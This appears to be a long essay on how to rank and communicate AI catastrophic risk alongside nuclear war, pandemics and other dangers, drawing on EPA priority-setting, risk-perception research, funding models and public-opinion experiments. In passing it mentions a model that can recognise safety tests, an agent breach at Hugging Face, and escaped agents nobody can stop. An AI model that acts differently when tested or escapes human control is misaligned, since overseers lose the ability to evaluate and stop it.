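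An AI model's rating would have to be able to fall as well as rise. New observations lowered the asteroid 2024 YR4 from level 3 to level 0 on the Torino scale within days, but it's unclear what could lower the rating of a model that can recognise safety tests. Each level would also need to come with advice on what to do. Otherwise a high rating would mostly frighten people, as the early Torino warnings did.

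Rating incidents after they happen would be more realistic. The International Nuclear Event Scale does this for nuclear accidents, with levels from 1 to 7. Raters could judge the Hugging Face breach by how far the agent got, what damage it did and how long people took to stop it. After some years, these ratings would give forecasters a consistent record of smaller failures, though they wouldn't give the probability of a worse incident.

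## Using a ranking to decide which safety work comes first

A government with a reliable rating for every danger would still have to decide where to spend money first. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its priorities with its experts' estimates of risk, and found that its priorities were closer to public opinion than to those estimates.

### The EPA's experts and the public

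For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They ranked each problem separately for cancer, other health risks, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. No problem ranked high on all four or low on all four.

The EPA (1987) then published an article by Frederick Allen, a task force member, that compared these rankings with national polls. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) also showed which problems the agency put the most effort into.

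| Problem | Experts' ranking | Public's rank out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | 1 | High |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | 7 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health only | 10 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare only | 15 | Low |

The public was partly right about hazardous waste. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought any of the waste was close enough to threaten their own health. The experts agreed that a few sites were very dangerous, but ranked the problem lower because few people lived near one. Allen thought waste sites also caused alarm because nobody had agreed to live with them and there was usually a company to blame. Indoor air pollution, by contrast, comes from familiar, useful products, so it is hard to blame anyone for it.

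The public ranked global warming last, which is a good reason to take the experts seriously. Allen suggested that people did so because its effects were far off and outside ordinary experience, it had many causes, and few people knew about it. A permanent loss of control over AI is also outside ordinary experience, though many people have now heard of it.

But the experts had to guess a lot. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, and little or none on hundreds or even thousands of others. They also deliberately ignored whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily and whether it was fair, so they and the public were partly answering different questions.

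The experts ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis, points out that some problems, such as industrial water pollution, ranked low because the agency had worked hard on them. The pollution might have come back if the agency had moved the money elsewhere. Similarly, if a company's filters stop most attempts to misuse its AI, a low incident count is no reason to cut the budget for filters.

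Public opinion helped keep money away from the larger risks, but GAO, the US government's audit office, also blamed the dozen or so environmental laws the agency had to enforce. Each law had its own standards, which left officials little freedom to move money between problems.

### Misjudged danger or different values

People may want money spent on a small risk because they overestimate it or because they care about more than the number of deaths. Friedman's survey of 100 risks helps separate these explanations. When Friedman asked which of two risks had killed more Americans in the past year, respondents were right 72% of the time. Across all the risks, their answers correlated with actual deaths at 0.82.

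Respondents ranked terrorism 51st for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents, but third for government spending. A belief that terrorism was especially deadly therefore can't explain its high priority. Respondents compared risks in pairs, so their answers don't show whether they overestimated the number of deaths. They thought terrorism was more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse, and that only nuclear war was more clearly the government's responsibility. They also gave priority to ordinary causes of death, ranking cancer and heart disease as the top two for spending.

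Friedman's findings are strong evidence that ignorance about which risks are deadlier doesn't explain most priorities, but much weaker evidence about AI. Someone can know that nuclear war killed nobody last year and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of one in the next decade. Friedman tested knowledge that people can pick up from everyday life, and nobody can learn the probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

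The survey also asked which risks should get an extra $1 billion. The answers closely matched those about total spending, with a correlation of 0.95. Friedman concludes that people wanted more money for these risks even given current spending. It's also possible that few respondents saw much difference between the two questions.

### Whether dread should count

A government has some reason to follow voters' priorities if they come from the voters' values. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagree about how strong that reason is when the priorities come from dread.

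*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's work, argues that people make so many mistakes about risk that policy should follow statistical evidence rather than their judgments. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) adds that people who neglect probability tend to exaggerate the benefits of prevention. The best argument for following the statistics is that more people die when money is misdirected. Suppose $50 million would save either 100 motorcyclists or five people living near a waste site. A government that chooses the waste site because it frightens voters lets 95 more people die.

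Slovic's side makes the good point that a count of deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as consent and fairness. Motorcyclists choose their risk, but people living near a waste site usually don't, so an expert who counts the two groups' deaths equally is also making a value judgment. *Fear of Democracy*, which Slovic wrote with the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others, argues that cultural outlook shapes how people see risk and helps explain why experts disagree. Leaving the decision to experts, as Sunstein recommends, could then mean replacing the public's values with the experts' own. A review of *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the related objection that Sunstein has to show that cost-benefit experts are right as well as that the public is wrong.

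A government can accept much of both arguments by giving consent an explicit weight and still multiplying by probability. If it counts a death without consent as two deaths, the waste site scores 10 and the motorcyclists still come first with 100. The waste site would come first only with a weight above 20. Some people might openly defend a weight that high, but anyone who finds it absurd and still puts the waste site first is doing so mainly for some reason other than consent.

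A survey could separate the two explanations by changing one detail at a time. If support for spending falls when the victims have agreed to the risk, people care about consent. If support hardly changes when the risk becomes 100 times smaller, they are neglecting probability.

Consent matters a good deal for AI, because people who have never used a chatbot could die from a virus designed with AI, while the profits from AI go mainly to its developers and investors. That's a reason to give those deaths extra weight, but not to rate them as more likely.

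### Why the largest risk need not come first

*Unfinished Business* ranked problems by how much risk they posed and left out the cost of reducing it. Morgenstern made clear that the agency needed to know both the risks and the costs to set priorities. The choice of where to spend the next dollar depends on how much risk it would remove, which economists call the dollar's marginal value.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic nuclear war this century. Spending the money on nuclear risk would cut that chance by one thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%. Spending it on AI would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by five thousandths of its current value. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the better choice depends on how likely the AI catastrophe is.

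| Chance of AI catastrophe | Cut from $100 million, in percentage points | Compared with nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 50 times as much |
| 3% | 0.015 | 15 times as much |
| 0.38% | 0.0019 | Almost twice as much |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | The same |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | Half as much |

The foundation would fund AI work first if AI's risk is above 0.2%, even though a risk just above that level would be much smaller than the risk from nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, experts estimated AI's risk at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, so AI work would come first under either estimate.

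The foundation is probably even less sure how much its money would achieve. If $100 million cut the AI risk by only a ten-thousandth of its current level, AI would come first only if that level was above 10%. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to fund.

The best choice also changes as money is spent, so a large lead for AI is a reason to start there but not to spend the whole budget there. Morgenstern suspected that the first work on a problem usually achieves the most per dollar, though his team hadn't tested this. Suppose the AI risk is 10%, and each further $100 million spent on it removes half as much risk as the last. The first $100 million removes 50 times as much risk as nuclear work would, the second 25 times and the sixth about 1.6 times. The seventh removes about 0.8 times as much, so it should go to nuclear risk.

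This is why some funders look for neglected problems. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* explains that the careers organisation's list of pressing problems differs from a poll of public concern partly because the organisation favours problems that get too little attention. The top two problems on its 2023 list were existential risks from AI and catastrophic pandemics. But neglect alone doesn't justify working on a problem, since hardly anyone works on preventing an alien invasion and that may well be the right amount of effort.

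Worry seems to be a poor guide to where money would help most. For *Existential Risks*, Gaskell had 150 people rank 11 dangers in June 2022 by importance, ease of reduction, neglect and worry. AI came tenth for both importance and worry. The worry ranking closely followed the importance ranking (a correlation of 0.86) but was almost unrelated to the rankings for ease (0.02) and neglect (0.11). This was a small student project, and participants disagreed so much about ease and neglect that the average ranks were close together, which makes the weak correlations unsurprising. Still, the disagreement suggests that most people have no settled view of which dangers money could reduce.

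### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

The foundation's example treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion, the AI catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad, counting only deaths. AI would then come first if its risk was above 0.125%. If extinction were 1,000 times as bad as the war because it also meant the loss of all future generations, that threshold would fall to 0.0002%.

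*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judged human extinction. Participants thought that humanity should prevent it, but most didn't find it uniquely bad, meaning that they didn't think the step from near-extinction with a recovery to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction.

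Most participants' view makes sense if the number of deaths is what matters. A catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would kill 6.4 billion people, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion deaths. Someone who thinks those further 1.6 billion deaths are the worse loss must care about something else, most obviously the generations who would never live.

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues plausibly conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. If so, an ordinary survey may miss a concern for the future that people have when reminded of it. But a prompt can also create an opinion, so it is unclear whether the prompted or unprompted answers better reflect what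 people think.

A funder who gives extinction a weight of 1,000 should say so openly, because that weight can decide the whole ranking and most people don't seem to apply anything like it unless prompted.

### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much the United States should spend on AI risk without ranking it against other dangers. He uses COVID-19 as a benchmark. The country lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people limited their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Jones suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile if AI poses at least as large a risk.

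The calculation uses the value US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. But spending that much would be worthwhile only if it removed the whole risk.

To allow for this, Jones built a model. Its main version has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The remaining risk is therefore

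0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports in an interview that Jones concluded the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

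The comparison with COVID-19 is the weakest part of the argument, and Jones says he doesn't want to dwell on it. The 4% of GDP was activity lost in a short emergency, not money budgeted for research, and he concedes there is little reason to think it was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues used the value of a life to estimate that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. That is seven times the actual loss, so the episode does little to confirm the method.

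The recommended spending would also cost about four times as much as its benefits are worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of spending as a share of a ten-year period, which understates that cost by a factor of ten. With the units matched, the optimal spending in the main version is zero until the risk is above about 2.4%, and it is 15.8% of GDP only if the risk is 10%. The simulations use the same model, so their average of 8.1% is probably much too high as well.

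The general case for spending more can still hold, because it depends mostly on how much the money reduces the risk. At $10 million per life, $100 million is worth spending if it saves ten lives on average. A 1% risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans, so the money has to cut the risk by only one part in 340,000. Jones's main version assumes that $100 million cuts it by about one part in 900,000, which isn't enough. If people in other countries count equally, the required cut falls to one part in 8 million, which Jones's estimate easily exceeds. The foundation in the earlier example expected to cut the risk by one part in 200.

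Nobody has measured which of these figures is closest to the truth. Jones treats a wide range of values as equally likely, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty. He also assumes that every dollar removes the same share of the remaining removable risk. If the first few billion dollars would pay for unusually useful work, as Morgenstern would expect, the model undervalues a modest programme. It could also overvalue a huge one, since there may not be enough trained researchers to spend $310 billion a year well.

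Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use similar economics to decide whether to develop transformative AI at all. They find that even if it raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if that risk were below 0.28%. This is lower than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but that estimate covers the whole period to 2100.

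### What current spending can and can't tell a funder

Growiec and Prettner describe spending on AI safety and alignment as close to 0% of world GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. That description covers a wide range of amounts, because even 0.01% of world GDP is more than $10 billion. The total also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could count the cost as either safety spending or product development.

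Totals for the familiar catastrophes have the same problem. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Supporters of deterrence would count much of that as preventing nuclear war, whereas the campaign would say it adds to the danger. The estimate of $10.5 billion a year for pandemics covers the extra money needed, not what governments already spend. NASA's DART mission cost about $325 million. By comparison, Friedman cites an estimate that the US government spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism.

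These figures cover different things over different periods, so dividing one by another is misleading. They do suggest that spending has little to do with expected deaths. But we can't tell from them where more money would help most, because a small budget may mean that a problem is neglected or that the useful work was cheap.

The search for large asteroids was useful and fairly cheap. Now that astronomers have found most of those over 1 km wide, the remaining chance of an impact is roughly 1 in 12 million a year. Even if such an impact killed all 8 billion people, which is very unlikely for an asteroid 1 km wide, removing that risk would save only about 670 lives a year on average. There is still a good case for finding smaller asteroids, but preventing human extinction is a weaker reason for planetary defence than it was before the search began.

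### Ranking AI failures step by step

A safety team also has to choose which AI failures to work on, and vivid ones can easily draw attention away from dull ones. An agent that escapes a test makes headlines, while thousands of slightly wrong answers about medicines may go unnoticed, much as indoor air pollution did in 1987.

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, developed a way to make such choices more carefully. They objected that most earlier rankings had described risks in inconsistent ways, and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable. They tested their method on 22 risks to pupils at an invented school. A team could apply it to AI failures like this:

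1. Define the failures so that they don't overlap. A virus designed with AI should count as either misuse or a pandemic, but not both.
2. Choose the attributes that matter, such as average deaths per year, deaths in the worst case, how far victims can avoid the harm, and how well anyone understands it.
3. Write a short summary sheet for each failure with the same attributes in the same order, including low and high estimates.
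4. Have each participant rank the failures alone, then say how much each attribute matters. Use those weights to calculate a second ranking, and ask the participant to consider any differences.
5. Let small groups discuss the failures and agree on a ranking, then have each person make a final one alone, so that nobody has to go along with the group.

The calculated ranking is especially useful for spotting when vividness has influenced someone's initial ranking. Suppose a participant initially ranks an escaped agent first, a fake video of a politician second and wrong medical advice third. They then give average deaths a weight of 40%, worst-case deaths 40% and victims' lack of choice 20%. The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 to 10.

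| AI failure | Average deaths | Worst case | Lack of choice | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that nobody can stop | 3 | 10 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Wrong medical advice | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Fake video of a politician | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |

The escaped agent stays first, but medical advice moves well ahead of the fake video. The participant may realise that the video seemed important only because it had been in the news. Or the participant may object that the table leaves out damage to elections, and then the team should add that as an attribute and recalculate. Either way, the participant and the team can now discuss the reason for the ranking. This is also a practical answer to part of the dispute between Slovic and Sunstein, because the team can count fairness and consent without basing the whole ranking on unexamined feelings.

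Some evidence suggests that the method works. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tried it with 218 risk managers and found that their overall judgments agreed reasonably well with the rankings calculated from attributes. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a national survey on homeland security and found that the method led to better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. Neither result proves that the rankings were correct. Participants who all read the same summary sheet will also share its mistakes, a serious concern for AI failures because their probabilities are so uncertain.

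EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* also calls the sheets "very labor intensive", because each one needs detailed research and repeated review. A sheet about earthquakes can stay useful for years, but one about AI agents may be out of date when the next model appears. A team could save effort by writing full sheets only for the failures that people rank very differently.

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* also points out that a ranking doesn't show how large each risk is. The top risk could be slightly worse than the second or a thousand times worse. Before spending anything, the team still has to estimate the size of the top few risks and how much each proposed project would reduce them. Suppose the best idea for stopping an escaped agent needs five years of research before anyone can test it, while spending $1 million on checking medical answers would prevent half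 the deaths they cause. The team could sensibly pay for the checking now and put the rest of its budget into the research.

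## Checking what the comparison does to an audience

After a safety team ranks dangers, it has to explain the ranking to people who weren't involved, and it may be tempted to just say "as serious as nuclear war". People who hear AI ranked beside nuclear war and pandemics might agree, worry more, or act, for example by signing a petition. They can have one of these reactions without the others, so a poll that measures agreement is weak evidence of whether anyone will act.

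### Agreement with the 2023 statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults and adjusted the results to represent the country. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked instead whether they supported it, 58% said they did and 22% said they opposed it. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of them agreed.

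Worry barely changed after the statement came out. Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about everyday worry in April, before the statement. By June, the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%, and the share who didn't worry at all had fallen from 27% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Comparing two separate surveys can't isolate the statement's effect, but there is no sign in them that it alarmed the country.

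The Center for AI Safety says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wrote the statement to overcome this. It may not have intended to alarm people.

People could also agree without thinking extinction was likely. On average, respondents put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 26%, but half said about 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%.

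### What people objected to

In a separate survey of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed with the statement and explained why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted their answers by theme, and one answer could fall under several.

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
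| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who put other priorities first were objecting to the comparison itself. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people did (43% versus 28%), which may help explain why young adults disagreed most in the June poll. Adding climate change might have satisfied some of them, but others would probably have said that AI doesn't belong beside it either.

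Only 31% of the sample disagreed, and 36% of those mentioned other priorities, so about 11% of everyone surveyed raised this objection. The sample wasn't representative, and people can't always say why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities warns that comparisons might provoke a backlash, but adds that someone can reject the comparison and still be very concerned about AI. It also notes that readers may interpret "alongside" differently.

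### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is.

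*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction has this effect. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

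Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about existential risks, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
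| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they corrected for this. Only three results in the table remained significant: both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm in the first study. The fall of 0.42, the table's only sign of distraction, just missed the threshold and didn't reappear in the larger third study. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

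This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers dismiss present harms. But people rated each harm separately, so they never had to choose between them. A test of distraction should also have people divide a fixed budget or choose which problem a government should tackle first. The experiments measured opinions right after a single exposure, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

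The critics are mostly concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a parliamentary committee devotes its only hearing of the year to extinction, it can't examine biased hiring software at a hearing that year, whatever voters think. Researchers would have to study hearings and grants, rather than readers, to find out how often this happens.

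### Whether everyday harms mobilise people better

Advocates who want action might do better not to mention extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. It recommends starting with harms people already care about, then using the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

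An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth.

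This method ranks messages well but doesn't show whether any of them works. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 28% after a message about extinction and 30% after one about jobs. The extinction message would be highly effective but could still lose most of its comparisons with the jobs message. The people in the test also didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may be better at getting attention than signatures.

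Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages and have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI. They also cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the 2023 statement and rose only in August 2025, amid news of suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of public interest, and awareness of the danger has grown. In rough surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest survey.

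Extinction may also have become less abstract since the test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August it described the Hugging Face breach instead, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The consultancy also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, so the breach may not explain the whole difference.

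Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, such as a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. However, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. Both findings can be true, since someone can see a high risk of scams or job losses without expecting a catastrophe. The seven-country result is also only a correlation. An advocate who wants a particular law may not need to persuade anyone that AI is like nuclear war.

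### A public talk at Harvard

A longer, more careful argument might persuade people when a headline doesn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions afterwards.

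About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 who knew a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

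Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%. But almost everyone had agreed before Soares spoke, so the event couldn't show how the comparison affects people who reject it.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate before the talk was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, so we can't extend the result to the general public. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results from the 89 who answered both overstate how persuasive the event was.

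Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because it seemed the expected answer, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares mention this social pressure. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject, or a sceptic's talk about AI, would have helped, as would asking everyone again a month later.

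AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how useful a control can be. In its informal main survey, 500 people each estimated the probability of doom before and after reading one of eleven arguments. One argument was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents rated it the third most compelling. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, much less than the Harvard event did, though reading a paragraph on a screen is very different from an hour of discussion.

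### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Agreement with the 2023 wording has ranged from about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 to 70% of 1,001 US voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll, both of which Kestin and Soares cite. In Australia, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports 80% agreement that preventing AI catastrophes should be a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. None of these polls tested a version that left out the other dangers, so they can't show whether the comparison raised or lowered support.

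There appears to be no published experiment that compares nuclear wording with pandemic wording, but large experiments have tested other ways of describing AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three experiments with 7,867 American adults, which tested ways of explaining AI and its biases. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read a story that either described one victim of AI or used statistics to show the scale of a problem. Both kinds of story raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more.

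Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly divide people into six groups. The first would read nothing, and the second would read that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The other four would read the same sentence with "alongside nuclear war", "alongside pandemics", "alongside nuclear war and pandemics" or "alongside climate change" added. With 1,500 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 59% and 64% agreement. The experiment would need 9,000 people, fewer than took part in the Zurich experiments.

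The researchers should measure agreement, worry and action separately. They could ask participants how strongly they agree with the sentence, how much they worry about AI and how likely they think extinction is, then offer them a real petition to sign. Asking participants to divide $100 among several dangers would show whether money for AI comes at the expense of the others. Participants could also choose between an arms treaty and an early-warning system for AI failures. If those who read about nuclear war preferred the treaty and those who read about pandemics preferred early warning, the comparison would be affecting which remedy people want as well as how worried they are.

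### How to present a comparison

Until someone runs that experiment, the existing evidence supports a few modest rules, one of which is to say which feature is being compared. People can examine the claim that "a permanent loss of control over AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war" because it is specifically about severity. Just saying "AI is like nuclear war" invites the reply that it's not that bad.

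A comparison should also come with a probability, the period it covers and what it is based on. For example, a speaker who quotes the 2022 tournament experts' 3% estimate for extinction should add that it covers the period to 2100 and is based on judgment. Explaining how long preparation takes would help with the many people who object that AI isn't a threat yet.

The last rule is to name the main difference between the risks. When AI is compared with nuclear war, for example, the difference might be that an AI agent can act without orders, and with pandemics it might be that developers can hold back a model.

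*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) follows some of these rules. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel writes that forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times as risky as flying, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. The arithmetic is reasonable, since flying kills about 150 people a year and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full airliners a day. Noetel also identifies whose estimates these are and notes that AI experts' figures would make the ratio 30,000.

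But Noetel calls this the level of risk that Australians "currently face", which hides the main difference between the crashes and the AI risk. One more sentence would have made clear that five crashes a day would be a certain and visible loss, whereas the AI figure spreads over many years a future catastrophe that may never happen.

These rules may make a comparison less persuasive. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument in a small early round, 21 people lowered their estimates of doom and only 7 raised them. In the main survey, the argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive. It mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, while respondents' initial estimates averaged 24%. A commenter suggested that seeing the lower number had led them to reduce their estimates. An advocate who judges success by how worried people become would be tempted to leave out both the probability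 and the difference. Someone who wants the audience to judge the danger accurately should include them and accept that some people will end up less worried.

A speaker can also test the wording by asking a few people who don't work on AI to explain in their own words what is being compared. If they say an AI disaster is as likely as nuclear war, when the speaker meant only that it could be as deadly, the sentence needs rewriting.
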